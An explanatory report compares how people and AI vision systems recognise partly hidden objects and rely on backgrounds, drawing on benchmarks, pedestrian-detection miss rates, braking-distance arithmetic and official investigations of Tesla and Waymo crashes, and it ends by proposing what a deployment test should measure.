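A network ignores an object's surroundings if it recognises the object without relying on the things that usually appear with it. Tables often stand among chairs and have plates on them, so a network trained on photographs of dining rooms can learn to output "table" whenever it detects chairs and plates.

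A system can have one of these abilities without the others. It might outline the wood and the cloth accurately but call the object a bed, because most of the large patterned cloths in its training photographs were on beds. It might name the covered table correctly in a dining room but miss it on a beach. Or it might recognise the table anywhere but be unable to mark which pixels are wood. Relying on scenery can raise a system's score on covered objects, because the chairs are still visible when the cloth hides the table.

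### Vehicles behind cats and sofas

In *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) found that people recognised heavily covered objects much better than networks did. They used photographs of aeroplanes, bicycles, buses, cars and motorbikes, with two to four unrelated objects, such as animals or furniture, pasted over each vehicle. In 77 per cent of the 500 test pictures, these objects hid 60 to 80 per cent of the vehicle. The models had trained only on uncovered vehicles.

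| Observer | Nothing covered | Heavily covered |
|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 93.3% |
| AlexNet | 89.8% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 54.0% |
| VGG16 | 94.7% | 62.6% |
| AlexNet with a Hopfield network | 77.7% | 46.0% |
| Part-based model | 92.9% | 67.0% |

The human score is probably too high. The 25 participants had unlimited time and could type any name for the object inside a red box. The researchers left out 5,359 answers that fitted none of the five categories or more than one. Counting these as errors would lower human accuracy to about 73 per cent, but that would be too harsh because the models had only five answers to choose from. The fair figure lies between 73 per cent and the reported score.

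The Hopfield network in the table is the kind that Tang and colleagues added to AlexNet to restore partial patterns. It raised accuracy from 40.9 to 46.8 per cent when plain masks covered the objects, but lowered it from 48.6 to 46.0 per cent when real objects covered them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a plain mask may only suppress activity in the network, while a cat in front of a car also activates units that respond to fur. Plain masks mainly test whether a network can manage with less evidence, while real objects also test whether it can discount misleading evidence.

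Their own part-based model first detected parts such as wheels and licence plates, then used the positions of those parts to identify the vehicle. Its accuracy on covered vehicles fell from 67.0 to 58.9 per cent when the researchers discarded the positions. The arrangement of the visible parts therefore helped, though the model still did worse than people.

*Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (2024) compared how well people and networks recognize partly hidden objects, using pictures with real and artificial covers. Recent convolutional networks were more accurate than early ones, and vision transformers were more accurate still, scoring only modestly below people.

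### Models that beat people at a glance

A year later, some models did better than people in *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion* (Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues, 2025), where 27 people and 24 models sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 categories, such as dog and car. Circular masks hid part of most photographs, leaving between 7 and 100 per cent visible. People saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, then a masking image.

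Several models were more accurate than people on the covered photographs, and the vision-language models stayed accurate even when very little was visible. For most networks trained without text, accuracy fell steeply as the masks covered more. Many of these networks also tended to answer "clock" or "bottle" whatever the photograph showed. Tousi and colleagues point out that clocks and bottles have features that resemble the circular masks, so these networks had apparently treated the mask as the object.

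The vision-language models made more sensible mistakes, such as confusing dogs with bears or trucks with cars. Even so, the confusions of the two best models matched people's only about half as well as people's matched one another's.

The researchers suggest that language helps a model infer the hidden parts, but the models used no text during the test. They were image networks trained first on captioned pictures and then on ImageNet's categories. Some had learned from about two billion captioned pictures, so their advantage may come from the amount of training rather than the captions. One network trained without text on more than 100 million images also beat people, which supports this explanation.

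The comparison also depends on how briefly people saw the photographs. In 200 milliseconds, people usually do not have time to move their eyes to a second place in the picture, so they see much of it only in blurry peripheral vision, whereas a network receives every pixel in full detail. Tousi and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit probably restricted people's use of context and prior knowledge. The result shows that some models recognise covered objects better than people do at a glance. Repeating the experiment without a time limit would show how much of that lead remains.

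The photographs are also a limited test of whether models can ignore what covers an object. The circles were plain, so they produced less misleading evidence than a cat or a sofa would. Because the masks were spread over the whole photograph, pieces of the background were often visible, and a model could answer "car" after detecting a road. The researchers suggest that models trained on large collections may use such cues more readily than people do. Some of the models' success with covered objects may therefore come from the scenery.

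### Questions about what the cover hides

Models do much worse when they have to reason about what covers an object than when they only have to name the object. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Visible*, introduced O-Bench, a set of 4,588 multiple-choice questions about 1,365 pictures. To make each picture, they took a photograph containing a fully visible object and added a computer-generated object that might cover part of it, so they knew exactly what was hidden.

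The table describes the five tasks as they would apply to the covered table and gives percentage scores for people and three of the 22 models tested.

| Task | Example question | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Opus | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship between two objects | Does the cloth partly cover the table? | 97.0 | 84.5 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 50 |
| Presence of a cover | Is the table partly covered? | 96.7 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 51.4 | 50 |
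| Description of the whole | Which description fits the complete table? | 91.3 | 66.3 | 51.1 | 60.1 | 25 |
| Reasoning from the whole | How many legs does the table have? | 84.0 | 51.1 | 37.4 | 41.8 | 25 |
| Amount hidden | What share of the table is covered? | 79.0 | 32.5 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 25 |
| Average | | 89.6 | 62.2 | 53.7 | 51.2 | 35 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average of any model. The human figures are imprecise because they come from only three volunteers, each of whom answered 500 different questions. But the 27-point gap between people and the best model is too large to be explained by this imprecision.

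Many models scored close to chance when asked simply whether something was partly covered. Their errors were mostly failures to report a cover that was there. This might reflect caution more than blindness, because a model may not consider a bottle "partially occluded" when something hides only a sliver of it. Eighteen of the 22 models did better when the question named both objects, which suggests that they sometimes overlooked a cover unless the question drew attention to it. (The two tasks had different wrong answers, so their scores aren't strictly comparable.)

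Caution can't explain the models' errors on the harder tasks, where they had to choose between four descriptions or numbers. On average, models chose the correct description of the whole object 57 per cent of the time when less than 20 per cent of it was hidden, and 37 per cent when at least 40 per cent was hidden. Extended reasoning improved three models' scores by about 5 points. Increasing a model's size helped up to a point. InternVL3 scored 46.0 with 14 billion parameters, 51.2 with 38 billion and 51.0 with 78 billion.

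These results are compatible with those from the photographs behind circles. Naming a covered car requires enough visible evidence to choose "car", while counting its wheels requires some idea of the hidden part. People also find the counting harder, as the two kinds of human completion would suggest. Tousi's models had also trained on ImageNet's categories before sorting its photographs, while O-Bench's models answered written questions zero-shot.

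*CAPTURE* (Pothiraj, 2025) found a similar gap in a counting test. When some of the objects were hidden, people counted almost perfectly, while GPT-4o and three other vision-language models made many errors, and made more as more objects were hidden. The models also made many errors when nothing was hidden, so part of the gap comes from difficulty with counting itself.

Models can also mix details of the cover into their descriptions of the object. *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (2026) marks the cover before asking a model to describe an object's hidden part. Without this step, the model often included details of the cover, which is like describing the wood under a floral cloth as floral. It also sometimes mentioned objects that suited the scene but weren't in the picture.

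As of October 2026, no O-Bench scores for newer models appear to be available. The closest evidence is *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tested eight multimodal models on visual tasks that people find easy. Given three attempts at each task, the models solved between 24.0 and 65.6 per cent. This suggests that basic visual weaknesses persist, but the benchmark covers many abilities besides handling occlusion.

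### An elephant in the living room

Object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it, had well-known problems with unexpected objects. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. Depending on where the elephant was, a leading detector of the time labelled it correctly, labelled it a chair or missed it altogether. The detector also missed some objects it had found in the original photograph, such as a cup and some books, and changed a chair's label to "couch".

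The researchers also measured how often this happened by sliding pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels and comparing the detector's boxes for the other objects with those for the original image. They scored each position by the average overlap between old and new boxes, counting a lost or relabelled object as zero. The score fell below half at 20.6 per cent of all positions, but at only 4.5 per cent of positions where the pasted object covered none of the others. Most of the disruption therefore involved covering something, though a new object could sometimes change how the detector labelled things elsewhere in the image.

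One likely reason is that a detector uses information from outside the object when it labels a box. In another example from the paper, a detector labeled a partly visible cat a zebra. It labeled the cat correctly when the researchers blanked out everything else, but labeled it a dog when they then filled the area outside the box with random noise. Pasting also creates unnatural edges, which may contribute to the errors. The strange combination of elephant and living room can't be the whole explanation, because copying an object to another place in the same photograph caused errors too.

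In Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, John Tsotsos suggests that people cope better because they can notice that a scene is confusing and look again, whereas these detectors processed the image once from start to finish. This fits the view that feedback matters, but the experiment didn't test it, since the researchers changed only the pictures. They also didn't time any people, though they accept that people need longer to recognise objects out of context.

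#### Unexpected objects in 2025

Vision-language models still had trouble with unexpected objects in 2025. In one example from *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 found the computer mouse in a photograph of an office but missed a prominent train. In another, it reported a ball on a baseball field that had none.

The researchers first asked 50 questions about whether a certain object was present, then asked about a less expected object in the same images. For instance, one photograph of a baseball field contained both a bat and a vehicle, and the new question asked about the vehicle instead of the bat. GPT-5's F1 score, averaged over "yes" and "no" questions, fell from 100 to 61 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. The images were the same, so their quality can't explain the drop. But the set was very small, and some of the new questions were harder for other reasons. One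 asked about a sheep in a picture of a cow, where an error could come from the cow's appearance as easily as from the countryside around it.

On a larger set of 2,000 questions, GPT-5 scored 78.6. It found 71 per cent of the unexpected objects that were present and correctly rejected nearly nine in ten of the absent ones. The selection method favoured objects that were small in the image, which made them harder to find. But GPT-5 also found only 84 per cent of the large objects, compared with 94 per cent of large objects in a standard test.

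Li and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, further on 600 questions of this kind, which raised its score from 79.6 to 82.8. It's unclear from 600 examples how far the improvement would go with more training.

Position also matters for newer detectors. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes adding computer-generated objects to street photographs and testing Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects specified in a written prompt. Whether it missed an object depended more on where the object was than on what it was. Even when every added object was a robot, the misses clustered in certain parts of the scene.

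### When the background gives the answer away

The elephant experiments changed several things at once. Other researchers have isolated the effect of scenery by cutting objects out of photographs and putting them on different backgrounds.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad categories, including dog, bird and vehicle. Networks trained on the backgrounds alone identified the missing object's category about 40 to 50 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by guessing. Backgrounds therefore contain useful information, and ordinary training rewards a network for using it.

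To test how much networks rely on the background, researchers pasted each object onto a background from another photograph in the same category and onto one from a photograph in a random category. Both pictures contain the same object and similar traces of pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures reliance on the background. For five networks trained on ImageNet, the difference ranged from 6 to 14 percentage points.

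They also found that for 87.5 per cent of the objects, at least one background made a network name the background's category instead. This is the worst case, since the researchers could choose the most damaging background for each object. With random backgrounds, the networks were usually still right.

Training on randomly paired objects and backgrounds raised one network's accuracy on such pictures by 17 points. This is expected on the learning view, since the background no longer helped to predict the label. But the network became less accurate on ordinary photographs, where the background is usually a reliable clue.

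Xiao and colleagues noticed that more accurate networks tended to depend less on backgrounds, but better networks still depend on them. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. They removed an object from each of 1,137 photographs and inserted others that were more or less similar to it. A table might replace a desk, for example, or a jellyfish. They measured similarity by how alike the two objects' categories were in the final layers of ten trained classifiers.

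On average, every model became less accurate as the mismatch between the object and its background grew. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points between the closest and most distant pairings. The decline remained when the researchers accounted for the object's size and position and for visible seams around its edge. However, some backgrounds made recognition easier as the mismatch grew, and these more often showed human surroundings than nature.

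The experiment shows that a wide range of image networks still rely on scenery, but it didn't test people or the newest vision-language models that answer in text. People also use context, so they might show some of the same decline, especially if they saw each picture only briefly.

#### Objects that the network found and then lost

Bersch and colleagues also looked inside a vision transformer to find out why it failed. They applied its final classifier separately to each image patch, which showed the category that each patch supported. In some errors, which the researchers call "found but lost", many patches supported the correct category but the network still gave the wrong answer. The correct category was among the network's top five answers in 98.7 per cent of these cases.

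The researchers then wrote a rule that sometimes promoted the network's second choice, mainly when the two choices were close and the patches supporting the second were clustered together. This raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the pictures they had used to choose the rule. The network evidently contained information about some objects it failed to name. However, in most of the additional errors caused by mismatched backgrounds, few patches supported the correct object.

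When the network was right, support for the object usually spread across most of the image, presumably including patches that showed only background, so the supporting patches can't be treated as an outline of the object. In the found-but-lost cases, support stayed in a small area. This network can therefore name an object correctly without separating it from the background.

### Marking which pixels are the object

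The best evidence for pixel assignment comes from segmentation networks, which engineers train to outline objects. O-Bench relies on one such network, because its photographs came from SA-1B, a public collection in which the network produced nearly all the outlines. Liu and colleagues still had to check their pictures by hand, in part because automatic depth estimates had missed objects that were already partly covered.

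Decoders fitted to BEiT showed that networks trained for other purposes also contain some of this information. But the activity that marked objects in BEiT depended only weakly on boundary shape, so such networks may rely on the differences in colour, texture and familiar content that photographs usually provide. A network that can outline objects in ordinary photographs might therefore not find the edge of a dark bird against a dark background.

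Vision-language models perform less convincingly. All eight models in *HumanSightBench* did worst on grounding, which usually means matching a description to the right place in an image, with scores from 11.6 to 31.7 per cent. A model's image network may encode an object's rough location even when the model fails to report that location accurately, so these scores don't show that the network lacks the information.

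*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Herrington and Swift, 2026) tested one part of this problem, deciding which surface is in front. When a nearby cloth is out of focus, its hem looks blurred even if the wood behind it is sharp, and people use this blur to judge depth. The models tended to follow the verbal rule that a sharp edge is closer, even when the picture showed otherwise. A model that applied this rule to the blurred cloth would wrongly place the wood in front and treat their shared edge as the wood's.

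### Which abilities current models have shown

Segmentation networks can assign pixels to objects in ordinary photographs, where colour and texture usually mark the boundary. There is much weaker evidence that models that answer in text can separate objects this way, or that networks can do so in pictures where those cues are missing or conflict with depth.

Some image networks can ignore a cover well enough to name the object behind it, even when most of the object is hidden. They have outperformed people when the covers were plain circles and people had only a fifth of a second to look. With real objects as covers, the best networks in the 2024 comparison came close to human accuracy. The 2025 vision-language models were much less reliable at judging how much was hidden or what the complete object looked like. No directly comparable test shows whether the 2026 models have caught up.

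None of the models tested has been shown to ignore the background completely. They usually recognise an object on an unfamiliar background, but less accurately, and they sometimes report an object because it suits the background. Ignoring the background completely might not be desirable, since it can help identify an object that is small, blurred or mostly covered. A more useful test would be whether a model stops relying on the background when the object is clearly visible. By that standard, the error with the train in the office is worse than a wrong guess about an object hidden behind circles.

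## What the difference means for driving and other safety-critical recognition

Neural networks help to drive cars and read X-rays, where recognition errors can harm people. When York University publicised James Elder's experiment with rearranged animals, he said that in busy traffic, vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians hide parts of one another and reach a driver's eye as "a jumble of disconnected fragments", which the brain has to group correctly. He argued that a traffic-monitoring system that detects only the separate fragments would fail at this and might misjudge the risk to vulnerable road users.

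Elder's experiment used silhouettes, not traffic. To get from silhouettes to an injured pedestrian, the argument needs four claims to be true:

1. Networks do worse than people on fragmented or rearranged test figures.
2. Networks also have trouble with partly hidden objects in ordinary scenes.
3. Complete driving systems, which have video and often several kinds of sensor, therefore miss things they need to react to.
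4. These misses injure people.

The first claim has plenty of evidence, at least for older networks, and the second has good evidence. The evidence for the other two is much thinner. The "therefore" is also weak, since a detector might miss a half-hidden pedestrian simply because half the visual information is missing. That would be a problem for any observer, even one that completes shapes exactly as people do.

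### Pedestrians who are partly hidden

CityPersons, a standard benchmark for pedestrian detection, consists of street photographs with a box marked around each pedestrian. A detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and an engineer sets the threshold a score must reach to count as a detection. A lower threshold finds more people but produces more false alarms. The usual measure of a detector's performance, the log-average miss rate, is the geometric mean of its miss rates at nine thresholds, which give false-alarm rates from about one per hundred images to one per image.

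*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) lists this rate for ten detectors published between 2018 and 2022. The table shows five of the detectors and their miss rates, in per cent, for pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall.

| Detector | At least 65% visible | 90–100% visible | 65–90% visible | Less than 65% visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
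| RepLoss (2018) | 10.9 | 6.3 | 13.4 | 52.9 |
| CSP (2019) | 11.0 | 7.3 | 10.4 | 49.3 |
| APD (2020) | 8.8 | 5.8 | 8.3 | 46.6 |
| BGCNet (2020) | 8.8 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 43.9 |
| F2DNet (2022) | 8.7 | not given | not given | 32.6 |

Most of these detectors performed almost as well when up to a third of a pedestrian was hidden, but their miss rates rose several-fold when more was hidden. Researchers usually compare detectors on pedestrians who are at least 65 per cent visible. The best score on that group barely changed between 2020 and 2022, while the miss rate for heavily hidden pedestrians fell by 11 percentage points.

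Some of these misses occur because the detector misjudges the hidden part of the body. A detection counts only if the overlap between the detector's box and the pedestrian's box is more than half of their combined area, and the pedestrian's box includes the hidden parts. If a van leaves 40 per cent of that box visible and the detector draws its box exactly around the visible part, the overlap is 0.40 and the benchmark records a miss. A car that braked for the smaller box would still have braked for the person.

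In KITTI, another collection of street images, a detector missed 27 per cent of largely hidden pedestrians and 3 per cent of visible ones, according to *Occlusion for Free* (2026). The hidden pedestrians were also further away on average (16.9 metres, against 13.2), which may explain a little of the difference.

It also matters which part of the body is hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports that detectors trained on CityPersons missed people significantly more often when any joint was covered, and did worst when the covered joints were in the lower body, as when someone stands behind a parked car and only the head and chest show. The detectors also missed people more often when they stood with their legs together, as people often do while waiting to cross.

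These studies support the claim that networks have trouble with natural occlusion. They don't show that people would do better on the same photographs, since none of the miss rates has a human score to compare it with. People would surely miss some pedestrians too when only a shoe or an elbow is visible.

### What half a second costs

At 50 km/h, a car travels 13.9 metres per second. If its software recognises a half-hidden pedestrian half a second later than a fully visible one, the car travels another 6.9 metres before it starts to brake.

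Feifel and colleagues use a simple formula for the distance at which an automatic emergency brake must detect someone:

*d* = *d*ₛ + *d*ᵥ + *v*²/(2*μg*) + *vt*

Here *d*ₛ is a safety margin of 2 metres, *d*ᵥ is the 4 metres from the car's rear axle to its front, *v* is the speed, *μ* is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road (0.3), *g* is gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²) and *t* is a processing time of 0.4 seconds. They calculate a distance of 22 metres at 30 km/h. At 50 km/h, the same values give 2 + 4 + 32.8 + 5.6, or about 44 metres, and an extra half-second of delay raises this to 51.

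Suppose a pedestrian stands exactly where the front of the car would have stopped without the delay. On a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the delayed car reaches the pedestrian at √(2*μg* × 6.9), which is 6.4 metres per second or 23 km/h. With a coefficient of 0.7, more typical of a dry road, the car would have stopped in a shorter distance, so the pedestrian is closer, and the delayed car hits them at about 35 km/h.

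The half-second delay is an assumption, not a measured effect of occlusion on any deployed car. It also matters only at certain distances, because a car has time to detect someone 100 metres away on a later attempt, and it can't stop for someone who steps out 5 metres ahead, however quickly it recognises them.

Benchmark scores mostly don't account for how close a pedestrian is to the car. With the cameras used for CityPersons, a person 22 metres away is about 190 pixels tall. Height in the image shrinks in proportion to distance, so the 50-pixel minimum includes people more than 80 metres away. Feifel and colleagues also found that the usual subset leaves out some people standing directly in front of the car, because their bounding boxes make them appear too heavily hidden. They propose a separate score for nearby pedestrians, but it covers only those who are clearly visible, so a half-hidden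 person 10 metres away is still grouped with one 80 metres away.

### What official investigations have established

The most relevant investigation of a camera-based system concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes but requires the driver to supervise it. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026, it moved to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, one fatal.

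In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD either did not detect that common conditions such as glare or airborne dust had impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

NHTSA has not established that a defect caused the crashes. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, still describes the failure to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver as an "alleged defect". Tesla's own analysis suggests that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

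Even if NHTSA confirms a defect, it will be only loosely related to visual completion. Glare and dust degrade a whole region of the image instead of placing one object in front of another. They may leave no clear edges to continue, so a network that completed shapes as people do could still fail to detect the car ahead. People also have trouble seeing through glare and dust.

More recent Tesla crashes provide less evidence. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three cases in federal filings, but parts of the records are redacted, and a report that a system was engaged doesn't show what caused the crash. In October 2026, a Tesla entered a closed stretch of freeway in California and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026),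 the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that any visual limitation played a part. Cones, flares and emergency lights marked the scene, so nothing suggests that a hidden object was the problem.

#### A child behind a parked car

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

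Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge, and braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour (roughly 27 to under 10 km/h) before contact. If so, the car did not fail to recognise a visible part of the child. Before that, the child may have been entirely hidden, and no form of completion can recover a person when no part of them is visible.

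Waymo also claims that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Responds Regarding Child Hit By Robotaxi* (2026). The figure comes from a model that the company describes as peer-reviewed, and it applies to a driver "in this same situation", so it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly. NHTSA is investigating that broader question because other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby during school drop-off. The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). It places the crash in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph one.

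Waymo's problems with school buses show that detecting an object isn't enough either. In December 2025, the company recalled its software because cars could pass buses with flashing red lights after slowing or stopping. The initial stop suggests the cars had detected something that required caution. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had fixed the problem, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

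None of these investigations has established that a driving system hurt someone because it could not complete a partly hidden shape. This is only weak evidence that it never happens, since the public records rarely describe what the software detected from moment to moment.

### An X-ray marker that helped predict pneumonia

Medical imaging provides a clearer example of a network relying on the wrong part of a picture. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from different hospitals. Pneumonia was far more common in X-rays from one hospital than in those from another, so a network could use an X-ray's origin to help predict the diagnosis. The networks could identify the hospital almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals did worse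 on images from a third.

This is a failure to ignore an object's surroundings, like recognising a table from its chairs, and is unrelated to completing a hidden outline. The researchers established that the networks could use the irrelevant cue, but they did not report harm to any patient. The case shows why hospitals should test a network on their own images before relying on it, since good results elsewhere might depend on a marker that their technicians don't use.

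### Engineering answers

The most direct remedy is to train detectors on more partly hidden people, though some designs also handle these cases specially. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) describes a detector that avoids discarding a pedestrian just because its confidence is low, which often happens when little of the body is visible. Its improvement in finding pedestrians came mainly from hidden ones. In example images of crowds, an ordinary detector's activity tended to merge neighbouring people into one blob, while the new detector's stayed centred on each person.

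Few photographs come with a record of what was hidden, so researchers often create training images for object completion by pasting one object over another. *Reasoning-Driven Amodal Completion* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) warns that models trained this way can fail when the objects blocking the view in real scenes look different from the pasted ones.

#### Predicting the hidden part

Amodal segmentation means predicting an object's full outline, including the part behind the cover. For a pedestrian behind a car door, it would estimate where the legs are and how far the body extends. *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* presents a system called AmodalCG, which produces such outlines by painting in the missing part with guidance from a language model. It works as follows:

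1. One network divides the picture into regions, and another judges which of them lie in front of the target object.
2. A small vision-language model looks at the visible part of the target and decides whether much of it is missing.
3. If so, GPT-4o proposes three possible boxes for the whole object, from tight to generous, and describes what the hidden part probably looks like.
4. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, paints the hidden part inside the tightest box.
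5. If the painted object touches the edge of the box, the system assumes that the box has cut it off and tries the next size.

The boxes are there because the generator tends to add extra objects when it has too much space to fill. The score is the finished outline's overlap with the correct one, measured the same way as for pedestrian boxes. On one set of everyday photographs, the average overlap was 92 per cent for lightly covered objects and 75 per cent for heavily covered ones. On a harder set, the averages were 84 and 52 per cent. AmodalCG did better than earlier systems on all the sets tested, but its outlines were least accurate for heavily covered objects, which are the ones a driver would most need it to complete.

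For a car, a more basic limitation is that AmodalCG starts with the visible part of the target already marked, so it can't complete a pedestrian whom the detector has missed. Running a large language model followed by up to three rounds of image generation would also be hard to fit into the 0.4 seconds in the braking formula.

Ambiguity is another difficulty. Fan and colleagues give the example of a cat partly hidden by a sofa, which might be asleep, sitting up or stretching. Their system produces several descriptions of the hidden part, with a confidence for each, and uses the most likely one when it must choose automatically. That makes sense for editing a photograph, but a driving system must also allow for less likely possibilities, such as a pedestrian whose hidden foot is already stepping off the kerb.

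Such systems are also hard to evaluate, because real photographs don't show the hidden part of an object. Fan and colleagues point out that some common scores measure only whether the visible part has been preserved, so a system can score well even if it leaves the object incomplete. Their alternative uses a vision-language model to rate the result, so its accuracy depends on how well that model handles hidden objects.

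#### Using time and other sensors

A car receives a stream of images, so its software can keep track of a pedestrian who walks behind a van and predict when they will reappear. Peters and Kriegeskorte found this "untethered" kind of representation missing from feedforward image classifiers, but engineers can build it as a separate tracking program. Tracking can fail, as it did when Tesla's FSD lost track of vehicles ahead, and it can't help with a child who was hidden behind an SUV from the start.

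Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar does so with radio waves. A person in a grey coat against a grey van may have no visible outline in a photograph, but lidar can separate the two if one is a metre closer. This solves part of the figure-ground problem without completion. Radar works well in glare and fog, so Tesla's move to cameras alone, beginning in 2021, is relevant to the investigation. NHTSA has asked the company by letter for all material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", but the letter doesn't include the document's findings.

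Neither sensor reliably detects a person behind a solid vehicle. Each also produces its own errors, and software that combines the two needs a way to handle conflicting readings.

A less demanding option is to recognise that someone is partly hidden without working out the hidden shape. *Occlusion for Free* does this by comparing two ways of estimating a pedestrian's distance from a single camera. When the estimates disagree, something is probably covering part of the person. Given a random pair of detected pedestrians, one heavily hidden and one fully visible, the method would give the hidden one the higher occlusion score about 91 per cent of the time. A car could use this score to judge when to be cautious about its distance estimate, though the method doesn't help with pedestrians the detector missed.

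### Whether a safe car needs human-like vision

Most of these answers don't make a network see as people do, and there is a good case that it doesn't need to. The car needs to stop, and it can do that with a distance measurement, a remembered position or a lower speed, without perceiving a continuous edge behind a van.

A recognition system that completed hidden shapes as people do would have its own risks. If a hedge hid the gap between two parked cars with level rooflines, the system might detect one long vehicle and miss the gap, from which a child could run out.

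Detecting an object that isn't there can also cause a crash, for instance if a car brakes hard for a nonexistent pedestrian and the driver behind can't stop. Feifel and colleagues distinguish such "ghost detections" from less serious false alarms, such as a second box around a real person. A system that completes shapes too readily would probably find more hidden pedestrians but also produce more ghost detections.

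The best argument against relying on engineered substitutes for visual completion is that people can use fragments in conditions nobody has prepared them for, while engineers have to anticipate when a substitute will be needed. Tesla's system for detecting impaired cameras was one such substitute, and its suspected defect is that it didn't recognise common conditions. But this supports broader testing more than it supports copying human perception, since a network could complete Kanizsa squares perfectly and still miss a car in the glare of a low sun.

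### What a deployment test should measure

A useful test would apply to the whole system, with all its sensors and moving images, and would record at least the following:

- **Misses by distance and visibility together.** The result that matters most is the miss rate for partly hidden people within braking distance at the car's actual speed. The test should also vary which part of the body shows.
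- **Delay.** Testers should measure the time from the first visible fragment to recognition, and from recognition to braking, then convert both into metres.
- **False alarms at the same setting.** A low miss rate means little if the car achieves it by braking for ghosts.
- **Awareness of poor visibility.** NHTSA's letter asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes to notice an obstruction and alert the driver.
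- **Caution near places that could hide someone.** The test should include parked vehicles with nobody behind them as well as vehicles with a child behind them, and record the car's speed before anyone appears.

To find out whether occlusion itself causes the errors, testers could repeat each scene with the same pedestrian at the same distance and remove only the object hiding them. If a company claims that its system is safer than a human driver, human drivers should face the same scenes, including the approach, so that they can slow down.

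Existing collections contain too few of the critical cases. *Occlusion for Free* bases its results for 5 to 10 metres on only ten different heavily hidden pedestrians. A detector that found all ten people in a sample of that size could still have a true miss rate as high as 26 per cent, using the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. It would have to find about 300 in a row to bring that limit below 1 per cent.
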